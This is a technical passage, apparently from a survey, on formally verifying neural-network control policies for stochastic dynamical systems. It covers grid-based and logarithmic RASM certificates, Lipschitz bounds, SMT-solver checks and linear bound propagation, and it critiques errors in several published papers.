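A finer grid can fix some failed checks but not others. Suppose the check fails at a grid point g, a non-target state with V(g) below λ. If the true expected value of V after one step from g is at least V(g), then g itself violates the RASM condition, and only the learner can fix this, by changing V or the policy. If the expected value is below V(g) but by less than the required margin, a finer grid may be enough, because the margin shrinks with the mesh. Badings and colleagues call violations that no refinement can remove hard violations, and their definition covers the other conditions too. For example, a state in the initial set where V itself exceeds 1 is a hard violation, but a state where only the upper bound on the surrounding cell exceeds 1 is not.

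The verifier splits the cells with removable violations and checks the smaller cells, repeating this until every check passes or a hard violation appears. If a hard violation appears, it sends all the current violations back to the learner. It never needs to recheck a cell that has passed, because the proof for that cell remains valid.

Refining only the cells that fail can greatly reduce the number of new cells. Suppose 1% of the 40,000 cells in the two-dimensional example fail and need a mesh ten times finer. Splitting those 400 cells produces 40,000 cells, while refining the whole grid would produce 4 million. Žikelić and colleagues refine the whole grid in every round. Their verifier also adds to the training data every reported grid point that misses the margin, so the learner may train on states where V already falls.

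Badings and colleagues choose how finely to split a failing cell based on the actual decrease in V at its point g. Let E be the computed average of V after one step from g. The check would pass at g with any mesh below (V_LB(g) − E)/K₀. This estimate is cautious because V_LB also rises as the cell shrinks, so they use the larger of it and 0.8·(V(g) − E)/K₀. The factor 0.8 allows for neighbouring points that may need a finer mesh. They never reduce the mesh by more than a fixed factor in one refinement.

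Suppose, again with invented numbers, that V(g) = 5, V_LB(g) = 4.98, E = 4.95, K₀ = 100 and τ = 0.001. The two candidates are 0.0003 and 0.0004, so the new mesh is 0.0004, and in two dimensions nine smaller cells cover the old one. Always reducing the mesh by a factor of ten would produce 100 smaller cells.

For the initial and safety conditions, they always use the fixed factor. Interval bound propagation gives better bounds there than Lipschitz constants do, so a formula based on Lipschitz constants would suggest needlessly small cells. They also say the hardest violations usually come from the decrease condition.

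The cause of a failed check can be hard to identify because the verifier computes only an upper bound on the average. If V(g) were 4.8 at the grid point in the worked example, the four noise cells would give an upper bound of 4.885, which is above V(g), although the true average of 4.735 is below it. So g would not be a counterexample, and a finer grid of states would not help there. More noise cells would help, since with 16 of them the bound falls to about 4.77. To prove that a grid point g is a counterexample, the verifier needs a lower bound on the average that is at least V(g). It can compute a lower bound from the same sum with minima in place of maxima, and Chatterjee and colleagues describe computing bounds in both directions.

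### Rounding errors

The proofs by Žikelić and colleagues and by Badings and colleagues assume exact real arithmetic, but a computer rounds after each operation. Both groups programmed their methods in JAX, a numerical library that uses 32-bit numbers by default. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.0000005 apart near 5 but about 0.06 apart near one million, where rounding may erase a smaller decrease in V. This matters for ordinary RASMs with very high thresholds, since p = 0.999999 requires values of V up to at least a million.

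Rounding errors also build up inside the networks. Each neuron in a layer of 128 adds up 128 products. If the absolute values of those products sum to 1,000, the worst-case rounding error of the sum in 32-bit arithmetic is about 0.008, which is more than the 0.005 by which the invented grid point passed. Actual errors are usually far smaller because they partly cancel, but a proof has to cover the worst case, and the published check accepts any positive excess over the margin, however small.

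The standard remedy for rounding error in interval arithmetic is to round every lower end down and every upper end up. The Lipschitz constants and the probabilities of the noise cells need rounding up too. Alternatively, one can bound the total rounding error and require every grid point to beat its margin by more than that bound. The paper by Žikelić and colleagues does not mention rounding, and its theorem relies on the interval bounds being correct. Without one of these remedies, the computation is not strictly a proof, though a certificate that passes by a wide margin is still strong evidence.

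The deployed controller also rounds, sometimes much more coarsely than the verifier. If the motor accepts only 256 evenly spaced commands between −1 and 1, rounding changes the action by up to 0.004. With L_V = 20 and L_f = 1, this can raise the next value of V by up to 0.08, so the guarantee for the exact policy may not hold for the rounded one. Adding L_V·L_u·δ to the margin restores the guarantee, where δ is the largest rounding error in the action.

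### States outside the box

In the pendulum equations of Žikelić and colleagues, the state can leave the box, as shown in the opening section. Badings and colleagues clip the velocity to between −5 and 5, but their state space ends at −0.7 and 0.7, so a run can still leave it.

If a run leaves the box, the proof fails without any visible sign. The neural network V still returns a number for states outside the box, where the verifier has checked nothing. A next state just beyond the edge might have a low value of V, which would lower the average at the grid point and could let it pass the check. From that state the system could go anywhere, and no condition would limit the probability of a crash.

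One of the two solutions already mentioned is to clip every state to the box. Clipping never increases the distance between two states, so L_f and K stay valid and the grid check needs no other change. However, the guarantee then applies to a system in which the pole stops at an angle of 0.7 instead of continuing to fall.

The other solution is to count every exit as a failure. The verifier then uses the value λ for any noise cell that might carry the state out of the box. This is valid because the RASM proof stops a run as soon as V reaches λ. For the same reason, the verifier may replace any value of V above λ in the sum with λ.

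Counting exits can raise the bound a lot near the edge of the box if the noise cells are coarse. Suppose that in the worked example any noise above 0.9 would carry the state out of the box. The whole cell from 0.5 to 1 then counts as 10 instead of 5.335, so the bound rises from 4.885 to about 5.47 and the check fails. If the verifier makes a separate cell for the noise from 0.9 to 1, which has probability 0.005, the exits add only about 0.023 to the bound.

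Gaussian noise requires one of these solutions because it moves the state out of any bounded box with positive probability. The transform to [0, 1] does not remove the problem. If the last cell runs from 0.99 to 1, it covers all noise more than about 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so no finite box contains the next states. With clipping, the verifier can use the maximum of V over the box for this cell. If it counts exits as failures, the cell contributes at most 0.01·λ, or 0.1 for a threshold of 0.9. Using more cells near the ends of [0, 1] reduces that amount.

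## Certifying probabilities close to one

A RASM has to rise from 1 to λ between the initial set and the unsafe set, and for a threshold of 0.999999 λ is a million. If d is the distance between the two sets, the Lipschitz constant L_V is at least (λ−1)/d. The natural logarithm of V only has to rise from 0 to log λ, which is 13.8 when λ is a million, so its Lipschitz constant can be as low as (log λ)/d. On the pendulum, where d is 0.3, the lowest possible constants are:

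| Threshold p | For V | For log V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 7.7 |
| 0.99 | 330 | 15.4 |
| 0.9999 | 33,330 | 30.7 |
| 0.999999 | 3.3 million | 46.1 |

A starting state outside the target can pass the grid check only if τ·K₀ is below 1. For the pendulum with p = 0.999999 and a very smooth policy (L_π = 1), K₀ is at least 34 million, so the mesh must be below 0.00000003. A uniform grid would then have about 2.3 quadrillion cells. With 144 noise cells per grid point and a billion boxes per second, one check would take ten years. Refining only the cells that fail would save at most a factor of ten, because the starting states outside the target fill a tenth of the box and all need this mesh.

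### The logarithmic RASM

Badings and colleagues, who published their method at a verification conference in 2025, avoid these numbers by training the network to be the logarithm of a RASM. A logarithmic RASM (logRASM) is a continuous function ℓ of the state that satisfies three conditions:

1. Initial condition: ℓ(x) ≤ 0 at every state in X₀.
2. Safety condition: ℓ(x) ≥ log λ at every state in X_U.
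3. Expected decrease condition: there is one number ε > 0 such that log E[exp(ℓ(f(x, π(x), ω)))] ≤ ℓ(x) − ε at every state x outside the target with ℓ(x) < log λ.

Let V = exp(ℓ). V is always positive, so ℓ may be negative. The first two conditions on ℓ are the initial and safety conditions of a RASM for V. The third means that the expected next value of V is at most e^(−ε)·V(x), so V falls in expectation by at least a fixed percentage. On a compact state space, ℓ has a lowest value m, so the expected decrease is at least e^m·(1 − e^(−ε)), and V is a RASM. V is also a multiplicative RASM with γ = e^(−ε), so the extra factor γᴺ in the bound on the failure probability applies to every logRASM for which V needs at least N steps to reach λ.

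In the walk on eleven states, the certificate V = 2^(x−2) rises by 128 between states 9 and 10, whereas its logarithm, 0.693·(x−2), rises by only 0.693 between any two neighboring states. Since V falls by 5% on average, the logarithmic condition holds with ε = −log 0.95, or about 0.051.

The logarithmic condition is stricter than requiring ℓ to fall on average. By Jensen's inequality, log E[exp(ℓ)] is at least E[ℓ], and the two are equal only if the next value of ℓ is certain. Badings and colleagues state the inequality correctly but conclude that it makes the new condition easier to satisfy. This must be a slip, because they then argue that the lower safety threshold outweighs the effect.

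Suppose ℓ is 5 at some state, and its next value is 4 with probability 0.99 and 10 with probability 0.01. The average falls to 4.06, but the logarithm of the average of exp(ℓ) is 5.61, which is above 5, so the condition fails. A jump from 5 to 10 multiplies V by 148, so it matters even at a probability of 1%. If the system sometimes gets thrown far towards the unsafe set under a policy, ℓ therefore has to be flatter, which limits the threshold the certificate can prove.

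### A margin that scales with V

The verifier checks a logRASM on the same kind of grid as a RASM. Let ℓ_LB(g) be a lower bound on ℓ over the cell around the grid point g, and let K₀ be L_ℓ·(L_x + L_u·L_π), where L_ℓ is the Lipschitz constant of ℓ. The check at g is

log E[exp(ℓ(f(g, π(g), ω)))] < ℓ_LB(g) − τ·K₀.

To see why this is enough for every state x in the cell:

1. For the same noise value, the next value of ℓ from x is at most τ·K₀ above the next value from g.
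2. So the next value of V from x is at most e^(τ·K₀) times the next value from g. This factor does not depend on the noise, so the same bound holds for the averages.
3. By the check, the average from g is below e^(−τ·K₀)·exp(ℓ_LB(g)).
4. The two factors cancel. The average from x is below exp(ℓ_LB(g)), which is at most V(x).

As with the ordinary check, the grid has finitely many points, so one ε works for all states.

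The margin is now a percentage of V, so if τ·K₀ is 0.02, V has to fall by about 2% at each grid point, whether V is 1 or a million. The ordinary check uses a single Lipschitz constant for V everywhere, and for V = exp(ℓ) that constant can be as large as λ·L_ℓ, because the exponential is steepest where V is near λ. The ordinary margin is then τ·λ·K₀ even at states where V is close to 1.

If p = 0.9999, K₀ = 20, the mesh is 0.001 and ℓ_LB(g) = 5, then V is at least 148.4 on the cell. The logarithmic check requires the expected next value of V to be below 145.5. The ordinary check subtracts 0.001·10,000·20 = 200 and requires a value below −51.6, which is impossible because V is positive. To accept an expected value of 145.5, the ordinary check needs a mesh of about 0.000015, which is 68 times as fine and requires about 4,600 times as many cells in two dimensions. Badings and colleagues give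 these results for an example with "K′ = 20", where K′ is the constant for V. The results follow only if 20 is instead the constant for ℓ and the mesh, which they do not state, is 0.001.

In general, the logarithmic check allows a mesh about λ/V times as coarse. In the example, this factor is about 10,000 near the initial set and falls to 1 as V approaches λ. The factor applies to two checks of the same function, though, and a RASM trained directly can be flatter than the exponential of a logRASM, but no RASM can have a Lipschitz constant below the values in the first table.

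For the pendulum certificates they trained for p = 0.999999, Badings and colleagues computed average Lipschitz bounds of 120 for ℓ and 0.47 for the policy. These bounds give a K₀ of about 690, so V has to fall by about 7% per step with a mesh of 0.0001. With the same policy, an ordinary RASM would have a K₀ of at least 19 million.

### Tighter Lipschitz bounds for the networks

The usual bound on a network's Lipschitz constant, the product of the layers' largest column sums, is often loose. Badings and colleagues improve it in two ways and illustrate both with a network that has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output:

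a = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂), b = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂), output = a + 2b.

In the first layer, x₁ has the larger column sum, 4 + 1 = 5. The largest weight in the second layer is 2, so the usual bound is 5·2 = 10. But this calculation multiplies the whole change of 5 by 2, when most of it goes through a, whose weight is only 1.

Weighted norms correct this by multiplying changes in a by ½ relative to changes in b. The column sum for x₁ is then 4·½ + 1 = 3, and the bound is 3·2 = 6. An algorithm finds the best norm weights by working backwards from the output. For a network with one output, the resulting bound is the largest entry of the product of all weight matrices after replacing every network weight with its absolute value. Here that product is (6, 3).

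The bound of 6 still ignores signs. Raising x₁ raises a and lowers b, so the two effects on the output partly cancel when both neurons are active. To capture this, one can write ReLU(z) as ½z + ½|z|, an *averaged* activation. The network is then the average of two functions:

- The first is linear, with the matrix product (2, 1), so its Lipschitz constant is 2.
- The second uses absolute values in place of ReLU, and the weighted bound of 6 applies to it.

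The average of 2 and 6 is 4, which is the exact Lipschitz constant of the example, because when only a is active the output is 4x₁ − x₂, which changes by 4 per unit of x₁. Averaging without weighted norms gives (2 + 10)/2 = 6. Each additional hidden layer doubles the number of terms, so the networks with three hidden layers in the experiments have eight.

Exact methods for computing Lipschitz constants are too slow to run in every round of the loop. Badings and colleagues compared their bound with LipBaB, which keeps improving its bound until it finds the exact constant. Once compiled, their computation took 0.0002 seconds. LipBaB took half a second to produce its first bound, which was 40% larger on average, and usually needed more than 100 seconds to beat theirs. The fast bound can still be loose. For the pendulum certificates at p = 0.999999, it was 120, while LipBaB put the true constant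 between 67 and 81 on average.

### Run times against the threshold

The main experiments use four two-dimensional tasks: the linear system, pendulum and collision tasks of Žikelić and colleagues, and a harder layout of the linear system. In the harder layout, runs start 1.3 to 1.4 from the centre along the first coordinate and must get past unsafe blocks to reach it. Badings and colleagues trained each starting policy with PPO for 100,000 steps, which took less than 30 seconds, and then ran the learner-verifier loop with ten random seeds and a limit of 30 minutes. They counted a setting as failed if three or more seeds timed out.

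With both improvements, every task succeeded at every threshold. The average times in seconds, without the time for PPO, are:

| Task | p = 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 47 | 50 | 52 | 51 | 42 |
| Linear system, hard layout | 103 | 109 | 110 | 138 | 175 |
| Pendulum | 77 | 71 | 85 | 107 | 137 |
| Collision avoidance | 69 | 68 | 94 | 122 | 137 |

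Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.999999 cuts the permitted failure probability by a factor of 100,000 but at most doubles the time. Badings and colleagues also ran the loop with each improvement alone and with neither, to see which matters more. The next table gives the highest threshold each version verified, with the average time in seconds in brackets.

| Task | Neither | Tighter Lipschitz bounds only | Logarithm only | Both |
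|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 0.999 (699) | 0.9999 (545) | 0.999999 (51) | 0.999999 (42) |
| Linear system, hard layout | None | None | 0.99 (668) | 0.999999 (175) |
| Pendulum | 0.8 (721) | 0.9 (191) | 0.999999 (218) | 0.999999 (137) |
| Collision avoidance | 0.8 (252) | 0.99 (391) | 0.999999 (227) | 0.999999 (137) |

Most of the gain in the threshold comes from the logarithm, and the tighter Lipschitz bounds mainly save time. The exception is the hard layout, which needs both for thresholds above 0.99.

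The version with neither improvement is a new implementation of the older method, and Badings and colleagues call its results generally competitive with the original results. It did far better on the linear system, where Žikelić and colleagues had proved 93.3%. But it failed to certify 0.9 on the pendulum and the collision task within 30 minutes, where they had proved 92.1% and 90.4% with a three-hour limit. How much the new method improves on the old one therefore depends on the time limit and on settings that may suit logRASMs better. The ablation is still convincing at the highest thresholds, because the required Lipschitz constants rule out an ordinary RASM there.

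The learner also differs from the earlier one. It has no penalty on the Lipschitz constants and no term that pulls the lowest value of the certificate into the target. The latter term made results worse at high thresholds. The mesh in the loss, which sets the margin for training, starts at 0.001 for most two-dimensional tasks and shrinks by 20% in each round. This makes the certificate easier to learn as the loop goes on, but the verifier then needs a finer grid.

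The noise in these tasks is bounded and mostly small, so certifying a threshold of 0.999999 does not show that a policy withstands rare, large disturbances. On the original linear system, as shown earlier, a simple policy reaches the target with probability exactly 1, so any threshold can be met. The bound also depends on the noise model, because the triangular distribution never produces a value beyond ±1, whereas a Gaussian with the same standard deviation does so in about 1.4% of steps. Badings and colleagues leave robustness to changes in the dynamics for future work.

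### Three and four dimensions

The triple integrator, the first three-dimensional task, extends the linear system by one coordinate. With both the logarithm and the tighter Lipschitz bounds, the loop took 453 seconds on average for a threshold of 0.9 and 454 seconds for 0.999999. With the logarithm alone, it took about 1,200 seconds at either threshold. With only the tighter Lipschitz bounds, it verified 0.9 but not 0.99, and with neither, it failed even at 0.9.

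As with the linear system, runs start right next to the target, [−0.2, 0.2]³. The first two coordinates are both between 0.2 and 0.25 (or both between −0.25 and −0.2), and the third is between −0.1 and 0.1. On the positive side, an action of −0.205 brings the first coordinate to at most

0.25 + 0.045·0.25 − 0.35·0.205 + 0.01 = 0.1995

and leaves the other two within 0.2 of zero as well. So one push reaches the target for every possible noise value. The task tests whether the verifier can handle a three-dimensional grid, but it isn't a hard control problem.

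The other three-dimensional task, in which a planar robot has to travel from the lower right of a square to the upper left past several unsafe blocks, is harder. Only the version with both improvements verified any threshold. It took 292 seconds at 0.8 and 400 seconds at 0.9999, where one of the ten seeds timed out, and it failed at 0.999999. The abstract's claim that the method consistently verifies probabilities as high as 99.9999% therefore holds for the two-dimensional tasks and the triple integrator, but not for the robot.

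For a four-dimensional test, Badings and colleagues used a drone whose state consists of two positions and two speeds. They started with a mesh of 0.06, compared with 0.01 in two dimensions, and each refinement could at most halve it. Even with 90 minutes per run, only 5 of 10 seeds succeeded at thresholds up to 0.9999, which would count as a failure under the rule for the other tasks. The paper's description of the unsafe set also contains a misprint that makes one box empty, because its third coordinate runs from 0.4 down to 0.3. Readers who want to repeat the test can look for the intended set in the published software, *Experiments for 'Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates'* (2025).

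### Starting from other policies

PPO trained the policies in these experiments with a penalty on large Lipschitz constants, which helps the verifier. To test other initial policies, Badings and colleagues trained policies on the two-dimensional tasks with four algorithms from a standard library (TRPO, TQC, SAC and A2C), using default settings and no penalty. They trained for 10,000, 100,000 and a million steps, then ran the loop with p = 0.999999.

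Most combinations succeeded, typically within two to ten minutes, but no single setting of the learner worked for all of them. With a high weight on the expected-decrease term of the loss, 5 of the 12 pendulum combinations failed. With a weight 100 times lower and a larger mesh in the loss, all 12 succeeded, but the loop failed on the hard layout for policies trained with TQC or SAC for a million steps. Policies trained for longer tended to take longer to certify, which Badings and colleagues interpret as a possible sign that they were over-trained for reward.

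The paper concludes that the method is reasonably robust to the input policy. The loop also updates the policy, so the certificates do not apply to the original TRPO or SAC policies, and the paper does not report how much the loop changed them.

### Beyond four dimensions

*Training with Hard Constraints* reports that discrete-time methods are mostly limited to low-dimensional systems because they partition the state space, and some also partition the noise. For continuous time, it gives certificates that hold at every state for systems with up to five dimensions. Its method based on sampled states reaches at least ten dimensions, but the guarantee is weaker because the certificate's conditions hold, with high confidence, everywhere except in a region that has low probability under the sampling distribution.

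That exception matters for thresholds close to one, because a region of tiny volume can lie in a narrow gap between two obstacles that every run has to pass through. If the certificate rises there on average, the supermartingale argument fails for every run and gives no lower bound on the reach-avoid probability. The sampled certificate proves its threshold only if someone also shows that the conditions hold inside the region, or bounds the probability that a run enters it.

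## Checking a certificate with SMT solvers and branch and bound

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver can check a certificate at every state without a grid, a margin or an exceptional region. It takes a logical formula over real numbers and searches for values of the variables that make the formula true. If there are none, it can often prove that.

### From a condition to a formula

A certificate condition is a claim about all states, whereas a solver searches for a single solution. The verifier therefore gives the solver the negation of the condition. For the expected decrease of a RASM, the negation is

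x lies outside X_T, and V(x) < λ, and E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))] > V(x) − ε,

where ε is a positive number chosen in advance. If the solver proves that no state satisfies all three parts, the condition holds everywhere. If it finds such a state, the violation is real, and the learner adds the state to its training data. If the solver runs out of time, the check proves nothing.

The solver needs an explicit expression in x, so each ingredient has to be encoded:

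- **ReLU units.** The equation y = ReLU(z) becomes "z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z < 0 and y = 0". With n units there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, although the solver can often discard many of them at once.
- **Dynamics.** Polynomials can go in unchanged. An algorithm exists for every formula built from polynomials, but its worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. No general algorithm exists once sines are allowed. The solver dReal handles them up to a tolerance: its answer "no solution" is reliable, but a solution that it reports may satisfy the formula only approximately.
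- **Finite noise.** If ω takes k values with known probabilities, the expectation is a weighted sum of k copies of V, one for each possible next state.
- **Continuous noise.** Here a program has to work out the integral beforehand. For a single unit and noise spread uniformly over [0, 1], E[ReLU(z + ω)] is 0 for z ≤ −1, (z + 1)²/2 for z between −1 and 0, and z + ½ for z ≥ 0. The average of a piecewise linear function can thus be quadratic.

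### A certificate with one neuron

One test program in *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (Abate, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) moves a robot along a line. The robot starts at x = 10. At each step it moves 2 to the left or 1 to the right with equal probability, and it stops once x is negative. Positions above 100 are unsafe. The certificate is a stochastic barrier function V, scaled so that V is at least 1 on the unsafe set. V(10) is then an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching that set.

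Suppose the learner proposes V(x) = ReLU(x)/100. Multiplied by 100, the negated condition is

0 ≤ x ≤ 100 and ½·ReLU(x − 2) + ½·ReLU(x + 1) > ReLU(x).

If x ≥ 2, the inequality becomes x − ½ > x, which is impossible. If x < 2, the first unit is off and the inequality becomes (x + 1)/2 > x, which is true for x < 1. The solver might return x = 0, where V is 0 but its average one step later is 0.005.

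The learner then shifts the function to V(x) = ReLU(x + 1)/101. For x ≥ 1, a violation would require x + ½ > x + 1, and for x < 1 it would require (x + 2)/2 > x + 1, which means x < 0. Neither is possible in the allowed range, so the solver reports that no violation exists. V also exceeds 1 for every x above 100. The robot therefore enters the unsafe set with probability at most V(10) = 11/101, or about 0.109.

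The true probability is far smaller. Let φ = 1.618… be the golden ratio. Since ½·φ⁻² + ½·φ = 1, φˣ stays the same on average, and φ^(x−101) is a valid certificate on the whole numbers. It gives a bound of φ⁻⁹¹, or about 10⁻¹⁹. Even with three neurons, Abate, Edwards and colleagues got a bound of 0.027, because a sum of a few ReLU units cannot closely approximate an exponential over such a wide range. A logRASM could represent this certificate as a straight line, but the condition for a neural logRASM contains exponentials, which are much harder for a solver to handle.

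### Learned proofs for probabilistic programs

The method began with proofs that programs halt. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2021), in *Learning Probabilistic Termination Proofs*, trained small networks as ranking supermartingales on sampled runs of a program and checked them with an SMT solver. In one example, a collector needs a given number of red and blue marbles and draws a red one with probability 0.01 and a blue one otherwise. The sum red + blue of the marbles still needed falls by 1 at each draw, but it has no lower limit, because the collector may go on drawing blue marbles after getting enough of them. The network

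ReLU(red) + ReLU(blue)

fixes this. It is never negative and falls by at least 0.01 on average until both counts reach zero. For ten marbles of each colour it bounds the mean number of draws by 20/0.01 = 2,000, while the true mean is about 1,000. The solver has to know that the counts are whole numbers. If red could be 0.001 with blue at zero, the average fall would be only 0.00001, and no single ε would work for all states.

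Training uses softplus instead of ReLU because softplus is smooth. Before the check, the verifier switches back to ReLU and rounds the weights to several precisions to give the solver a few candidates. Rounding cannot invalidate the proof, because the solver checks the rounded network in exact arithmetic. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy report that their prototype is slower than three existing tools but handles the widest range of single-loop programs, including some with Cauchy noise, which has no mean.

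The 2023 paper extends this from halting to probabilities. Its solver, Z3, searches for a violation of any of three conditions at once: V is at least 1 on the unsafe set, V does not rise on average elsewhere, and V is below a proposed bound p at the start. A binary search then lowers p. The researchers ran the method ten times on each of 17 programs and compared the results with linear certificates, found by linear programming using Farkas' lemma. No linear certificate existed for four of the programs. The networks gave clearly better bounds on six others and slightly worse ones on the remaining seven, which are simple enough for a single neuron.

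The table shows three of the programs, with neural certificates trained on the exact formula for the average. The exact probabilities are calculated by hand from the source code.

| Program | Neurons | Linear bound | Neural bound | Exact probability | Time for the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot beside a cliff | 4 | 0.4546 | 0.0591 | below 10⁻⁸ | 29 s |
| Hardware with two fault rates | 3, then 1 | 0.1819 | 0.1356 | 0.118 | 8 s |
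| Hardware with one fault rate | 1 | 0.0181 | 0.0184 | 0.0178 | 3 s |

The last row assumes that the counter in this loop should start at 1 and that the 0 printed in the paper is a misprint. Each pass of the loop causes a fault with probability 0.001 and advances the counter with probability 0.4995, until the counter reaches 10. Starting from 0 gives an exact fault probability of 0.0198, which is above the supposedly proved bounds. Starting from 1, as the printed code for the two fault rates does, gives 0.0178, which is consistent with them.

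Both papers use neural certificates but no neural policies. A ReLU policy could go into the formula the same way as the certificate, but the formula would become very large. If the pendulum's policy and certificate each had 256 ReLU units and the noise had only two values, the formula would contain one copy of the policy and three of the certificate, for a total of 1,024 units.

### Neural controllers in FOSSIL

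The software tool FOSSIL handles neural policies, but only for systems without noise. In *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023), the user supplies the system's equations, the relevant sets and the shape of the network. The tool trains a certificate, along with a neural controller if the user wants one, then checks the certificate with Z3, dReal or CVC5. The paper's introductory example uses only five neurons with squared activations, so the certificate is a polynomial.

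FOSSIL can prove that every run reaches a target while avoiding an unsafe set. It can also prove that runs stay near the target afterwards, which a RASM does not prove. The formula contains no average, and in continuous time it contains the derivative of V along the motion, which is an explicit expression. The controller has its own training loss, which rewards motion back towards the origin and does not depend on the certificate. Edwards and colleagues consider only systems modelled by ordinary differential or difference equations, so FOSSIL does not certify a reach-avoid probability below 1.

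### Linear bounds and splitting

A third kind of check bounds the network between two linear functions on each region of states. The earlier example network has a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x − 0.5) and output a − 2b, for x between 0 and 1. Its true output range is [0, 0.5], but interval bound propagation gave [−1, 1]. Linear bounds preserve the dependence of a and b on x. Here a equals x, and b lies between ½·(x − 0.5) and ½·x. The output is therefore at least x − x = 0 and at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which matches the true range.

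The bounds can be looser than this. The lower line for b may have any slope between 0 and 1, and a slope of 0 would give an upper bound of 1 on the output. The CROWN algorithm computes such lines for a whole network by working backwards from its output, and it can treat the system's dynamics as an extra layer. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the region and repeats the calculation on the pieces, where the activation functions are closer to straight lines.

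Branch and bound identifies which regions need further work. Suppose the verifier must show that V is at least 1 on the unsafe set. On three regions, it finds that the minimum of V lies between 1.4 and 1.6, between 0.8 and 1.2, and between 0.95 and 1.5. The overall minimum is then at most 1.2, so it cannot lie in the region where V is at least 1.4, and the verifier drops that region. It splits the other two and continues until every remaining lower bound is at least 1, or until the upper and lower bounds on the minimum are nearly equal.

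### Neural stochastic barrier functions

Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, applied this check to stochastic systems. Their certificate B is non-negative, at most γ on the initial set and at least 1 on the unsafe set. Unlike an ordinary barrier function, it may rise, but by at most β per step on average:

E[B(x′)] ≤ B(x) + β at every safe state.

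The system then stays safe for H steps with probability at least 1 − (γ + β·H). With γ = 0.01, β = 0.001 and H = 10, the bound is 0.98.

To check the condition, the verifier divides the states and the noise into cells. For each pair of cells, it finds a linear function of the state x and the noise v that is an upper bound on B at the next state x′. Averaging this function over a noise cell requires only the cell's probability and its contribution to the mean of the noise, which have simple formulas for common distributions such as the Gaussian. Summing the results over the noise cells gives a linear upper bound on E[B(x′)]. The verifier then subtracts a linear lower bound on B(x). The difference is linear, so its maximum over a box of states lies at a corner.

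This removes two sources of looseness in the interval approach. First, both terms are functions of the same x, so changes that affect them equally cancel. Second, the verifier no longer replaces the noise in a cell with its worst value. In the earlier example, where V at the next state was 4.735 + 0.6·ω, four noise cells gave an upper bound of 4.885, while a linear bound gives the exact average, 4.735, with a single cell. The same calculation could check a RASM, whose decrease condition requires the maximum difference to be at most −ε outside the target.

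Mathiesen and colleagues compared networks with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units against sum-of-squares polynomials up to degree 15, over a horizon of ten steps. The table gives the certified probability of staying safe.

| System | State variables | Best polynomial | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear population model | 2 | 0.999761 | 0.999969 |
| Polynomial system | 2 | 0.681383 | 0.991664 |
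| Car with a fixed steering rate | 3 | 0 or no result | 0.870272 |

The networks took a few hours each, while the polynomials for the linear model took minutes. None of the three systems contains a neural policy, but the method would allow one because it can also propagate linear bounds through a policy network.

The published proof is wrong for runs that leave the state space. The paper defines such runs as unsafe, but the proof sets B to 0 outside the state space. If every state inside is safe, the constant function B = 0 then satisfies all the conditions and gives a safety probability of 1, even though Gaussian noise can push the system out. Setting B to 1 outside the state space repairs the proof. The error matters for the car, whose heading has to stay between −π/2 and π/2. If the stated noise parameter of 0.01 is a variance, the heading leaves this range within ten steps in at least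 5% of runs, and the certificate does not count these runs as failures. The 0.87 therefore needs to be checked again.

*Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2022) uses linear bounds on a neural network that models the dynamics, and finds a polynomial certificate by sum-of-squares programming. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies linear bounds to control barrier functions, which prove that a safe action exists at each state. A separate program then chooses the action.

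### How the three checks compare

| | SMT solver | Grid with Lipschitz constants | Linear bounds with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | ReLU or polynomial units, a few dozen at most | Hundreds of units | Hundreds of units |
| Dynamics | Polynomial, or others with a tolerance | Any with a known Lipschitz constant | Any with computable linear bounds |
| Noise | Finite, or with an explicit formula for the average | Any that the verifier can divide into cells | The same, with the mean over each cell |
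| States | May be unbounded | Bounded box | Bounded box |
| Main obstacle | Combinations of active units | Dimension and steepness of V | Dimension and looseness of the bounds |
| After a failed check | A state that violates the condition | A violation, or too coarse a grid | A violation, or too large a region |

In 2022, Mathiesen and colleagues put the limit for SMT solvers and the related mixed-integer programs at 20 to 30 neurons in two or three hidden layers, but the largest network in the experiments of Abate, Edwards and colleagues had only four neurons. Within its limits, a solver can cover an unbounded state space, needs no Lipschitz constants, and returns real counterexamples, except that dReal's solutions are approximate. Linear bounds allow much larger networks and avoid a single worst-case constant for the whole state space, but the number of regions can still grow exponentially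 with the dimension.

Each check also requires trust in different software. A bug in an SMT solver, or in the translation into a formula, could produce a false proof. Some solvers, including CVC5, can output a proof that a smaller program verifies. The other two checks use simpler calculations but usually run them in floating-point arithmetic, so they need outward rounding. The grid check also needs a correct Lipschitz constant for the dynamics. Even a solver's exact proof does not cover rounding in the deployed controller.

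Scale remains the main difficulty. In a December 2025 review, *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate calls for solver-based methods that can handle larger systems and for better maintained tools. The review also describes work by Rickard and others that drops the solver and uses the training samples to give a statistical guarantee. This avoids the solver's size limit but, as with the sampled certificates of the last section, does not prove that the conditions hold at every state.

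## Continuous time and tasks with several stages

Most of the certificates so far are for systems that move in discrete steps. A real pendulum moves continuously, and a proof about its position every 0.05 seconds doesn't cover the time in between. In a discrete-time model, a fast robot can get from one side of a thin wall to the other in a single step without a collision.

### The generator

A stochastic differential equation describes a noisy system in continuous time:

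dX = f(X, π(X)) dt + g(X) dW.

The drift f gives the average direction of motion and the diffusion g sets the strength of the noise. W is Brownian motion, which changes over a short time Δt by a random amount with mean 0 and variance Δt.

With one state variable, X changes over Δt by about f·Δt plus noise with variance g²·Δt. Expanding V to second order gives an average change of about (f·V′ + ½·g²·V″)·Δt. The expression in brackets is the generator of V, written GV. For several variables it is

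GV(x) = Σ fᵢ·∂V/∂xᵢ + ½·Σ (g·gᵀ)ᵢⱼ·∂²V/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ,

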